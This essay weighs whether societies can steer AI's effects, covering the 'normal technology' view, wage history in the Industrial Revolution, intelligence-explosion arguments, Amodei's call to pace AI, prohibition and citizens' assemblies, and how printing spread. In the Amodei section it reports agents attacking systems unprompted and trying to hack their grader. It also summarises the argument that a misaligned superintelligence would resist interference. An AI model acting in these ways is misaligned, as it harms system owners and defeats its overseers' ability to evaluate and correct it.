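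Palmer also gives reasons to doubt that early control would have worked better. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why Leonardo was a saboteur, Gutenberg went broke, and Florence was weird*, she describes how Petrarch, who survived the Black Death, hoped that a classical education would produce rulers who served the public. Patrons paid for libraries and tutors, but the princes who grew up with them fought bigger and nastier wars. Much later, medical students used the same classics to think about atoms and disease, which Petrarch never intended. The programme's introduction also includes her point that censors usually worry about the wrong things. Inquisitors raiding an underground bookshop in Enlightenment France didn't mind the Rousseau and Voltaire, but were outraged by technical treatises on the Trinity.

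These stories are a good warning against trying to steer a society two centuries ahead. They are less relevant to a harm people can already foresee, such as typists losing their jobs.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more detailed case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They reject technological determinism. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should control, and because they expect its largest effects to take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't mean minor.

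*AI as Normal Technology* starts by separating four stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, such as an AI code editor, an example from Narayanan's slides of the same title for the World Bank. In adoption, people decide to use a product. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first use to general use, and it is often the slowest stage because it can require companies to reorganise and legislatures to change the law.

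Different constraints slow each stage. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing itself. Self-driving cars improved in a similar way, as better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on the road can kill people. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the learning in each sector, and sometimes in each firm. And a high score on a bar exam is weak evidence that a model can practise law, because the exam tests memorised knowledge more than the skills lawyers use with clients.

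Electricity is the main historical case for this view. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, the gains barely showed in productivity statistics. Factory owners who simply installed electric power saved little. The large gains came when they redesigned whole buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. Better generators alone would not have sped up these changes much.

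Slow diffusion matters for collective agency because, in this account, most of AI's benefits and risks arise when people use it rather than when companies develop it. Hospitals, courts and regulators therefore have many opportunities to decide how people use a model after a lab has trained it. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that firms often have their own reasons to be careful. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that social media went differently. Harm was hard to trace to a particular product, competition pushed companies towards recommendation-driven feeds, and regulators were slow.

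The essay leaves out military AI, where Dafoe's argument about competition is strongest. That is a reasonable limit for one essay, but its case for calm therefore doesn't cover the uses of AI that states would find hardest to give up.

### Resilience and nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that promote resilience over those that promote nonproliferation. Resilience is the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Nonproliferation limits who can obtain powerful AI, through measures such as export controls on chips, licences for building models, and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

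A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a phisher, so training a model to refuse would either block honest users or fail to stop dishonest ones. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work against phishing whoever wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor want similar defences against other threats, such as screening orders for materials usable in biological weapons. They also argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that if only a few models exist, one flaw can affect everything built on them, much as worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

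Most of their proposals would help whether or not AI becomes far more capable than people. These include early warning systems, whistleblower protection, compulsory incident reports and more technical expertise in government. But they acknowledge that some measures, such as promoting open models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing those cautiously and being ready to change course, which is close to Collingridge's preference for decisions that people can correct. That advice is hard to apply to open models, because a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

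The essay also makes two predictions that would count against it if they failed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on LessWrong, expects both predictions to fail. It grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be roughly right about the labour market in 2035, but argues that it matters more whether AI will change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did.

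### What the authors conceded in 2026

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Derek Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is a normal technology and accepted only part of the argument that it is. He agreed that its effects on jobs had so far been slow, but thought its dangers might justify extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies can release.

Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that they had never relied on slow diffusion to deal with misuse. A company may need years to reorganise around AI, but a criminal can use a new hacking tool on the day it appears. Their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability, and on how well a society prepares.

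Kapoor and Narayanan use the history of computer security to defend this view. Freely available programs have long been better than unaided people at finding software flaws. Defenders could use the same programs, with better access to their own systems, and software became safer. But the transition was painful, and at one stage fifteen-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI could upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk. They write that the transition will not be "smooth by default" and call governments' record on resilience underwhelming.

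This is a substantial concession. If open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, as Kapoor and Narayanan say, then a hospital has only months to prepare, and they describe a federal government that struggles to coordinate its agencies or pass laws. They conclude that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking. A reader could as easily conclude that restrictions are needed to give governments time to improve, and Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree. They say that restricting access may help in the short run, and that voluntary testing before release could give defenders a head start.

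Narayanan's position on recursive self-improvement has shifted further. In September 2025, a guide in the pair's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, said that their framework would hold even if AI systems began improving themselves, because the main limits on AI's power lie outside the systems. Ten months later, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference that the framework is correct "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement makes future impacts very different from past ones. He was not very worried about this possibility, and still thought that no achievement in a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work.

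In a Substack post that September, Narayanan wrote that he expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is hard to specify and hand over, and that this human bottleneck helps them stay in control. Fully closed-loop self-improvement could change that, so he considers it a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power used in training. This is an important change from the original essay, which focused almost entirely on how people use AI, because it identifies a way of developing AI that a government might need to restrict before anyone uses the result.

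Researchers disagree about how close AI is to this exception. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reported that when they asked leading AI agents to do open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Narayanan has said that agents might overcome such weaknesses soon. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) described an estimate that suggests AI may be closer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two, and attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI help with writing code. METR stressed that the estimate was uncertain, and Anthropic, which had commissioned the report, redacted the most useful evidence.

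Doubling the speed of the work, with people still directing it, would leave defenders less time between one hacking capability and the next, and slow diffusion protects least against hacking. It would not be a closed loop, and it wouldn't make factories or courts reorganise any faster.

Although Kapoor and colleagues describe AI as a "normal" technology, they now say that adapting to advanced AI will take "dramatic institutional change". They criticise both people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and those who expect superintelligence to sweep every obstacle away. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, slow clinical trials will hold back new medicines, so someone will have to work out how to make trials faster without making them less safe. Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024) reaches a similar view by comparing AI with printing. It recommends overseeing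 AI's effects instead of the technology itself, but says that governments need new agencies for this because those designed for industrial problems can't do it.

### Who gets the gains

Even a society that adapts successfully may share the gains very unequally. In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson disputed the assumption that better technology eventually raises everyone's wages. They argued that this happens only if the technology makes additional workers more valuable to employers, usually by creating new tasks for them, and if workers have enough power to claim part of the gain.

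Output per worker can rise without increasing employers' demand for workers. If a factory replaces 90 of its 100 workers with machines, output per worker rises sharply, but the owner may have no reason to hire an eleventh person or to pay the remaining ten more. When a technology creates work for designers, mechanics and clerks, employers compete to hire people. Workers' gains also depend on their power. Acemoglu and Johnson describe how medieval lords and the Church took most of the gains from better farming. British workers gained more from industry in the later nineteenth century, after they had organised and begun to win the vote.

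This version of the adaptation view requires much more than Palmer's. Safety nets compensate people after a technology displaces them, whereas Acemoglu and Johnson also want governments to influence which technologies companies build, for instance by subsidising tools that help workers and ending tax rules that favour machines over employees. Such steering faces the objection from Barnett and colleagues that a fully automated service will cost less than an assisted worker. In a 2024 lecture at the Global Priorities Institute, Acemoglu argued that current AI development pushes people aside by prioritising automation and limiting independent human decisions, and that a different direction could strengthen human agency.

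### Engels' pause

The Industrial Revolution is the strongest historical reason to worry about relying on adaptation. Britain did adapt, and its workers eventually became much richer, but many died before that happened. In *Engels' pause*, Robert Allen (2009) named the delay after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s.

Allen compared output per worker with the average real wage, the wage adjusted for the cost of living. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent but the real wage rose by only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent. Real wages did not grow from 1800 to 1830, when the famous inventions were spreading. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century to around half by the middle of the nineteenth, and recovered only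 around 1900.

Other historians had blamed the delay in wage growth on bad luck, including poor harvests, the Napoleonic Wars, and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. Allen thought growth itself caused the delay. New machinery made capital more valuable, and the rate of profit rose from about 10 percent to more than 20. Owners saved and invested much of this profit, but they took decades to build up enough capital for the new technology. Wages rose in line with productivity only after that. His model, in which savings come from property income, reproduces both the delay and the later rise in wages without wars or tariffs.

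Nicholas Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, replied with newer data, and specifically warned economists against using the pause as a template for AI. He calculated that Allen's own method should give a rise in output per worker of 39 percent between 1780 and 1840, and the newer data gave 38.4 percent. Estimates of wages over the same 60 years differ much more:

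| Wage estimate | Rise in average real wages, 1780–1840 |
| --- | --- |
| Feinstein, the figure Allen quotes | 12% |
| Feinstein's money wages with Allen's cost-of-living index | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

With Clark's figure, the pause disappears. But Crafts saw no good reason to prefer the two higher estimates, and Allen rejected Clark's earlier series as well. Crafts's main objection holds even with the lower wages. Labour's share of national income is the real wage divided by output per worker, if the same prices are used for both. Allen had adjusted wages for the prices of what workers bought, such as food, while British industry increasingly produced cotton cloth and other goods that were getting cheaper. After correcting for this, Crafts found that labour's share rose slightly, from 55.8 percent in 1800 to 60.2 percent in 1860. The share going to profits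 also rose, mostly at the expense of landlords.

Crafts therefore sees a period of slow growth with little to share. By 1820, output per worker had risen only about 16 percent in 50 years, and workers' purchasing power about 12 percent. Population was growing so fast that, by earlier standards, wages should have fallen by roughly a quarter. This weakens the claim that machines enriched factory owners at workers' expense. It also gives little support to the expectation that workers will gain quickly from major inventions, because 12 percent over 50 years is a small gain, and the average hides the people whose trade disappeared.

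Palmer would say that governments now know how to cushion such a period. But Britain already had a safety net of a kind in the poor law, which Allen mentions paid men to stay in the countryside, and wages still didn't keep up with output. Narayanan and Kapoor treat industrial exploitation as a precedent, and want governments to strengthen safety nets and redistribute some of the gains from AI. Allen's model suggests that heavy taxes on profits could have delayed the investment that later raised wages. But that depends on property owners doing nearly all the saving, which was truer in 1800 than it is now in countries where ordinary workers have pension funds.

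Allen and *Power and Progress* also differ on why conditions improved. In Allen's model, wages recover because capital accumulates. The model's good fit doesn't prove that politics was unimportant, since the model leaves out unions and the vote. Both explanations could fail for AI, and for the same reason. Nineteenth-century capital needed people to operate it, which made workers more valuable as capital grew and made strikes effective. If AI systems can also operate the new machines, more investment need not raise wages, and employers have less to fear from a strike.

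Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move into supervising AI and specifying what it should do, much as factory workers moved from manual labour to overseeing machines. That shift would let workers keep some bargaining power through the transition. If it doesn't happen, workers will depend much more on the vote, which most British working men still lacked in 1840. They would then do better to secure a share of the gains while employers still need them.

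## The view that choice remains but time is short

People who hold the third position agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that societies can influence what AI does to them. But they doubt that societies can rely on correcting harms after they appear, because AI may raise too many new problems too quickly. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, researchers at the organisation Forethought, made this case in detail in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems take over most research, including research on AI, and soon become far more capable than people.

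### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse begin by imagining that all the science, technology and political change of 1925 to 2025 had happened in the ten years after 1925. Physicists would have discovered nuclear fission in mid-1926 and tested a bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War would have lasted about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

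Speeding up technology tenfold would have changed more than the dates of events, because people would still have thought, argued and learned at their old speed, and many institutions keep fixed timetables. During the Covid pandemic, American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because they must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. A second version of the thought experiment therefore keeps technology at its historical speed but has everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

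AI could do most of the thinking in research, which is the reason to expect something like this. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that computing power for the largest training runs was growing 4.5-fold a year, and that better algorithms were cutting the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year. They estimate that these gains together cut the computing needed to run a model of fixed ability about tenfold each year, while the supply of computing for running models grows 2.5-fold. If both trends continued, the number of AI researchers of a given quality would grow 25-fold a year. This growth hardly matters while AI contributes little to research, but once AI does as much research as all human researchers together, total research effort soon grows at nearly the AI rate.

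How much technology would speed up depends on diminishing returns. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard economic model:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^−2.4

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology, and α is a constant. The exponent on S is below one because doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, since some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent on A is negative because new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. When research effort grows by 4 percent a year, technology settles at a growth rate of 0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4, or 1.25 percent. For technology to grow ten times as fast for a decade, research effort would have to jump about 21-fold at the start and then grow by 40 percent a year, for a total increase of roughly 600-fold over the ten years.

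MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and limited equipment. In their conservative scenario, the largest training runs have already stopped growing by the time AI matches human researchers, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

### What the argument depends on

The compressed decade rests on four premises:

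1. AI systems become able to do almost all the mental work of research. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this within two decades and think it could happen well within one.
2. AI research effort then keeps growing by about 2.5-fold a year or more for a decade.
3. Extra thinking keeps producing new technology, even where experiments are slow and equipment is scarce.
4. Countries and companies don't agree to slow down.

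Runaway self-improvement isn't on the list. Most inventions that help researchers give them a single boost. The first successful plain-paper copier, released in 1959, must have helped its manufacturer's engineers a little, but photocopiers did not improve explosively as a result. For AI software to improve explosively, each doubling of research effort would have to at least double the software's performance, many times over. MacAskill and Moorhouse give this roughly even odds, and their conservative scenario assumes that it doesn't happen.

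The third premise is the weakest. MacAskill and Moorhouse defend it partly by averaging across fields, so that enough progress in mathematics and computer science could count as a century's worth even if medicine stood still. But governments would face few decisions because of a century of progress in mathematics, and the thought experiment is alarming because of its bombs and wars. The result also depends on how sharply returns to research effort diminish. At the economist Phil Trammell's suggestion, they tried a harsher model in which progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort. In that model, a ten-million-fold increase in effort makes technology grow about 20 percent a year, not far above the 15 percent needed. They admit that the case is no longer clear, especially if ideas also get harder to find.

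Narayanan and Kapoor would add that invention is only the first stage and that diffusion can take decades. That is a good reply about the economy as a whole, but a weaker one about technologies that matter as soon as one group has them, such as a new weapon. The practical conclusion also holds without the full tenfold speed-up, since even thirty years' worth of invention in a decade would put legislatures under great strain.

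### Which problems can wait

Many people who expect superintelligence think that only alignment needs work in advance. In their view, nothing else will matter if alignment fails, and superintelligent advisers can solve the remaining problems if it succeeds. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. For example, AI may make years of searching for new drugs by hand redundant, and preparing now for nanotechnology has limited value because it will probably come late.

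Other problems could arise before more advanced AI can help solve them. A moderately capable AI system might let a small group take over a country, and a later superintelligence couldn't restore the balance of power if that group controlled it. Some remedies also take years, however good the advice is. Governments have to negotiate treaties, officials have to learn enough to follow events, and politicians and chief executives usually stay in their posts for years. In 2025, civil servants in sensitive jobs in the United States and Britain could not easily use the most powerful public models, and changing the rules on access also takes time.

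MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that countries may be able to agree to share power only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. Before anyone wins the race to superintelligence, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's future power and resources to a 20 percent chance of getting everything. Afterwards, the winner would have no reason to share. They concede that it would be very hard to make a promise to share credible. They think AI researchers' leverage is also temporary, because researchers can now refuse to work for companies that cross certain lines but will lose most of that influence once AI can do their jobs.

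MacAskill and Moorhouse compare waiting for certainty to buying home insurance after smoke appears under the kitchen door. Croy objected to Collingridge that preparing for unknown harms costs money. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that much of the preparation is cheap, and that some of it, such as teaching officials to use AI, would be worth doing anyway.

They suggest slowing the explosion, but also starting it sooner. Faster progress on algorithms now would leave less room for a sudden jump later, so the change might spread over a longer period. So someone can believe time is short and still want parts of AI research to go faster.

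### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei came to support slowing AI down during 2026. In June, he compared legislatures to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Congress can take several years to act, and in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of a country full of geniuses. Amodei thought legislatures were often slow for good reasons, because governments have grave powers and shouldn't use them hastily. At that point, his main remedy was to get governments to act, with binding tests for the largest models.

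By September he wanted to slow the technology as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program that graded their performance. The damage was small, but he feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

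Amodei also explained that he had thought a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compared studying them to solve alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of work on them, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

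This is a good argument about laboratory research, but it leaves out the slow work that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. Diplomats can start setting up an inspection system, and governments can train the inspectors, before anyone has a dangerous model to inspect. They could have used time gained in 2023 for this work, although few governments were interested then.

The case for pacing also depends on the claim in Amodei's November essay that the odds of disaster are not fixed, because otherwise a delay would only postpone the danger. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts this instead of arguing for it. To answer people who want a ban, Amodei needs to show that careful developers would run only very small risks. That is much harder than showing that they run smaller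 risks than careless ones, which few people would deny.

### Whether a lab should set the pace

Any limits on the pace of AI would bind Anthropic's competitors as well as Anthropic. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that Amodei is sincere and agreed that commercial racing makes the dangers worse. But Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit the company. For example, governments would make its rivals adopt tests that Anthropic already runs.

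Karpf was particularly critical of the plan for embedded evaluators, outside inspectors who would work inside each lab with the same access as employees. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Inspectors who earn a fifth as much as the lab's employees will eventually apply for jobs there, and if they earn the same, their salaries will come from people with a stake in the company. Amodei had cited bank supervisors as a precedent, but Karpf replied that they are effective only because governments require them and can impose heavy fines.

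Amodei asked governments to require the same of other frontier labs, so he wasn't relying on goodwill alone. But he wrote that developers would lose no commercial advantage from coordinated pacing. That would make pacing easier for companies to accept, and would also tend to keep the leading companies ahead. This self-interest gives the public a reason to want someone other than Amodei to choose the speed, the inspectors and the penalties, though it doesn't make slowing down a bad idea.

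The same objection applies to executives who want to take more risks. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, quoted Altman as saying the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people having agency, and answered that nobody had elected Altman to make that choice. Many Americans seem to want a different choice. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, collected five national polls from 2026, in which between 55 and 77 percent of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The questions differed, and people who want slower progress may not accept its drawbacks. President Trump, whom voters elected, has rejected a slowdown because he wants the United States to stay ahead of China.

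### The case for prohibition

Some people accept that time is short and conclude that slowing down is not enough. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement. Under the prohibition, developers would have to wait for evidence of safety, whereas under most regulation a government has to show that a product is dangerous before it can stop a company from developing it.

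Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a stronger version of the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers train a modern AI until it behaves as they want, rather than writing its goals into it, and a system with quite different goals could behave the same way during training. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would have reasons to stop people from interfering with it, and would be able to. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but nobody would survive this one. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international halt, with governments monitoring the advanced chips that AI developers need.

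The main disagreement with Amodei is over whether lessons from today's models will apply to superintelligence. His own comparison with bacteria is a reason to doubt that they will. If researchers could learn so little about the models of 2026 from those of 2023, they may learn little about systems far beyond human ability from the models of 2026. Amodei could reply that today's models already cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers can at least study the right kinds of behaviour. Neither side can settle this by experiment before someone builds superintelligence.

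Amodei called stopping or pausing both infeasible and undesirable. He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are large, and that people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. Fear of authoritarian rivals also counts against the slowdown he himself proposed, though less than against a ban. A ban would also rule out some useful systems. Nobody knows in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence, so a safe limit would have to be well below that point.

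Public support, the second condition in the 2025 statement, favours restraint for now. Austin cited a poll in which 63 percent of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data center construction while the country puts safeguards in place. Scientific agreement is a harder condition to apply, because someone would have to decide which scientists count and how many can dissent before the condition fails.

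### Letting citizens decide

Another proposal takes the decision away from companies and governments. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang argued that labs and states would do better to slow down together than to race, but that each needs assurance the others will keep to the deal. Evaluators who work for the labs and apply the labs' own risk thresholds can't give a rival government that assurance. Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, favour a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of labs and governments. In such assemblies, ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, hear evidence and deliberate before making recommendations. Ireland and France have both held them.

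A global assembly would take years to organise, which is a problem if time is short. Landemore had acknowledged a month earlier, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, that there might not be time, and proposed three stages. First, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do, and would have draft principles ready within months. Second, people would discuss the draft with each other online in real time. Third, if there was still time, local and national assemblies would meet, and a global assembly could then amend or replace the earlier results.

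Companies have already run small public consultations of this kind. In 2022 Meta held online discussions about harassment in virtual reality with nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a model on principles from about 1,000 Americans, and it was less biased than the standard model in some areas. Neither consultation asked how fast a company should develop its main product.

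Landemore acknowledges other weaknesses. AI models would summarise the answers, and when The Economist compared 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries, the models' answers often reflected more extreme values. The labs would also control the first stage. The principles would have no legal force, and Landemore expects them to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gained influence over decades. That is slow for a danger that may be a few years away.

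*what an ai citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that an assembly could meet before an emergency, while there is still time to deliberate, and set the limits within which officials may act. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a clear sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. An assembly could decide now what governments should do when that sign appears. Officials could then act quickly with some public authority, if their government had agreed to follow the assembly's decision.

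### Whether people would use the extra time

More time helps little unless people use it, and the recent record is discouraging. Governments have had more than three years since the first calls for a pause, and many of the resulting American measures concern disclosure. Politicians often act only when a problem becomes urgent, so slower progress in AI might slow preparation too. Companies might also keep buying chips and improving algorithms during a halt in training, then make a large jump in capability when it ended.

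Slowing down helps most with work that AI can't speed up. AI systems already assist with research, so slower progress in AI may also slow safety research a little. Negotiators, courts and voters work at human speed and would get the full benefit of an extra year. Amodei mentions public deliberation as one use of the time, but most of his argument is about alignment research.

The design of a slowdown also affects whether people waste it. If a lab has to wait a fixed six months, it can spend them preparing its next model. If it has to wait until inspectors finish testing its current model, it has a reason to help the inspectors, but also a reason to press for easier tests. Karpf saw this danger in inspectors who depend on the company.

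### What delay costs

Delay can also lead to deaths. Amodei wrote that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure just a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Barnett and colleagues used a similar hope to argue for moving quickly.

Whether slowing AI down is worthwhile depends on the size of the risk, as some rough arithmetic shows. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent a third of these deaths, and slowing down for a year postponed all of the cures by a year, 20 million more people would die. The world has about 8 billion people, so reducing the chance that AI kills everyone by a quarter of a percentage point would save the same number on average. Someone who thinks a year of preparation would cut that chance from 10 percent to 9 should accept the delay, because on average it would save four times as many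 lives as it lost. But the delay would be a mistake in the view of someone who thinks the risk is tiny or that people would waste the year. These figures are illustrative and leave out future generations.

The 20 million figure is probably too high even if AI is that good at medicine. Pacing limits new capabilities, but doctors and scientists could go on using the models they already have, and specialised tools could keep improving. AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and scientists can build on that work without a superintelligence. A new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through American or European regulators, and Amodei expects AI-designed drugs to overload the system unless governments reform it. If drugs are already waiting for approval, discovering one a year later delays its arrival to patients by less than a year. Faster approval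 could save lives whatever the pace of AI development.

A ban with no end date is harder to justify than a slowdown of a year or two. Each additional year of delay leads to about as many deaths as the one before, while the most useful preparations probably come first. Supporters of a long ban therefore need to believe that the danger remains large even after years of safety research, as Yudkowsky and Soares do.

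## How Europe and the Ottoman Empire absorbed printing

The history of printing is an unusually long record of how societies respond to a new information technology, and people cite it for opposite purposes. Barnett and colleagues list the press among the technologies that rulers tried and failed to control, while Palmer takes it as evidence that people adapt. Governments chose some of the responses, such as copyright law. Others, such as the spread of presses across Germany, came from many private choices that no government directed.

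### Two and a half centuries of responses

Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable type in Mainz around 1450. The main events that followed were far apart:

| Year | Event | Years after Gutenberg's press |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1486 | The Archbishop of Mainz requires approval for books translated into German | 36 |
| 1517 | Martin Luther's Ninety-Five Theses start a war of pamphlets | 67 |
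| 1538 | Henry VIII requires official approval for books printed in English | 88 |
| 1559 | Pope Paul IV issues the first Roman Index of Prohibited Books | 109 |
| 1605 | A Strasbourg printer starts what was probably the first weekly newspaper | 155 |
| 1695 | English licensing lapses | 245 |
| 1702 | London gets its first daily newspaper | 252 |
| 1710 | The Statute of Anne creates a copyright with a time limit | 260 |

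Hardly anyone regulated printing in its first few decades. The economist Jeremiah Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, noted that as a new occupation it fell outside the guilds' rules. The main obstacle was money, since a set of equipment cost as much as a craftsman earned in four to ten years, and a printer had to pay for the paper long before selling the books. According to the introduction to Palmer's interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Gutenberg went bankrupt, and printing took off only in Venice, where a printer could give ten copies to each of thirty captains sailing to different cities. By 1500 the price of books had fallen by about two-thirds.

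The Church had little reason to object to printing at first, because it was one of the printers' best customers. It ordered indulgences, liturgical books and propaganda for its crusade against the Turks. Pamphlets gave it a reason to object. They were often about eight pages long, cheap and easy to hide, and literate people read them aloud to those who couldn't read. Luther's 30 publications sold more than 300,000 copies between 1517 and 1520.

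Palmer's claim that Luther's theses were in print in London within seventeen days is probably wrong. *Printing and Protestants*, by the economist Jared Rubin (2012), lists Leipzig, Magdeburg, Nuremberg and Basel as the places where printed editions quickly appeared, and no London edition from 1517 seems to survive. The podcast's introduction has a weaker version, in which the theses reached London in that time, and a fast courier could have managed that. But the earliest firm evidence of the theses in England is a copy that Erasmus sent to Thomas More in March 1518, about four months after Luther wrote them, which was still quick for a Latin text on a technical point of theology.

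The authorities' first response was also quick. In 1521, four years after the theses, the Holy Roman Emperor banned Luther's writings and ordered people to burn them. The ban failed because princes and city councils that sympathised with Luther ignored it. The Index, a list of books that Catholics could not print or read without permission, came 38 years after the ban, when much of northern Germany was already Protestant. The adaptation lag for printing therefore depends heavily on the starting point. Rulers took more than a century from the first press to build a lasting system of censorship, but only about four decades from the first pamphlets that frightened them.

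### What a press did to a city

Printers preferred large towns, universities and places with a rich backer, and such places might have prospered without a press. To measure the effect of the press, researchers have to separate it from these advantages.

Dittmar identified 205 cities that had a press by 1500 and combined them with estimates of city populations at intervals of a century. He used population as a measure of prosperity because deaths outnumbered births in early modern cities, so they grew only if they attracted migrants. He first compared cities while adjusting for their size, ports, rivers, universities and political status. Among 495 cities, those with an early press grew by 0.19 log points (about 21 percent) more than the others between 1500 and 1600. They had shown no clear growth advantage in the century before.

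The second method uses distance from Mainz. Casting metal type required an exact mixture of lead, tin and antimony, which printers kept secret, and nobody published full instructions until 1540. Nearly all the early printers were Germans, and most had learned the trade from Gutenberg's circle or its apprentices. As they spread outwards, cities near Mainz were more likely to get a press. If distance from Mainz affected growth only through printing, it can serve as an instrumental variable, which isolates the part of press adoption unrelated to a city's prospects. With this method the estimated advantage rises to 0.58 log points, or 78 percent. Dittmar also tried distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and none of them gave a significant result.

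The larger figure is much less certain than the smaller one. Its standard error is 0.29, so the true effect could be close to zero or large enough to triple a city's size. The check on earlier growth is also weaker than it looks. Cities far from Mainz seem to have grown more slowly even before printing, and the estimate for that period is larger than the one for the sixteenth century (−0.05 against −0.03), though too imprecise to be statistically significant. When Dittmar compared cities within the same country, the earlier pattern reversed, but that result was not significant either. Some of the growth may also have been diverted from cities without a press, in which case Europe as a whole gained less.

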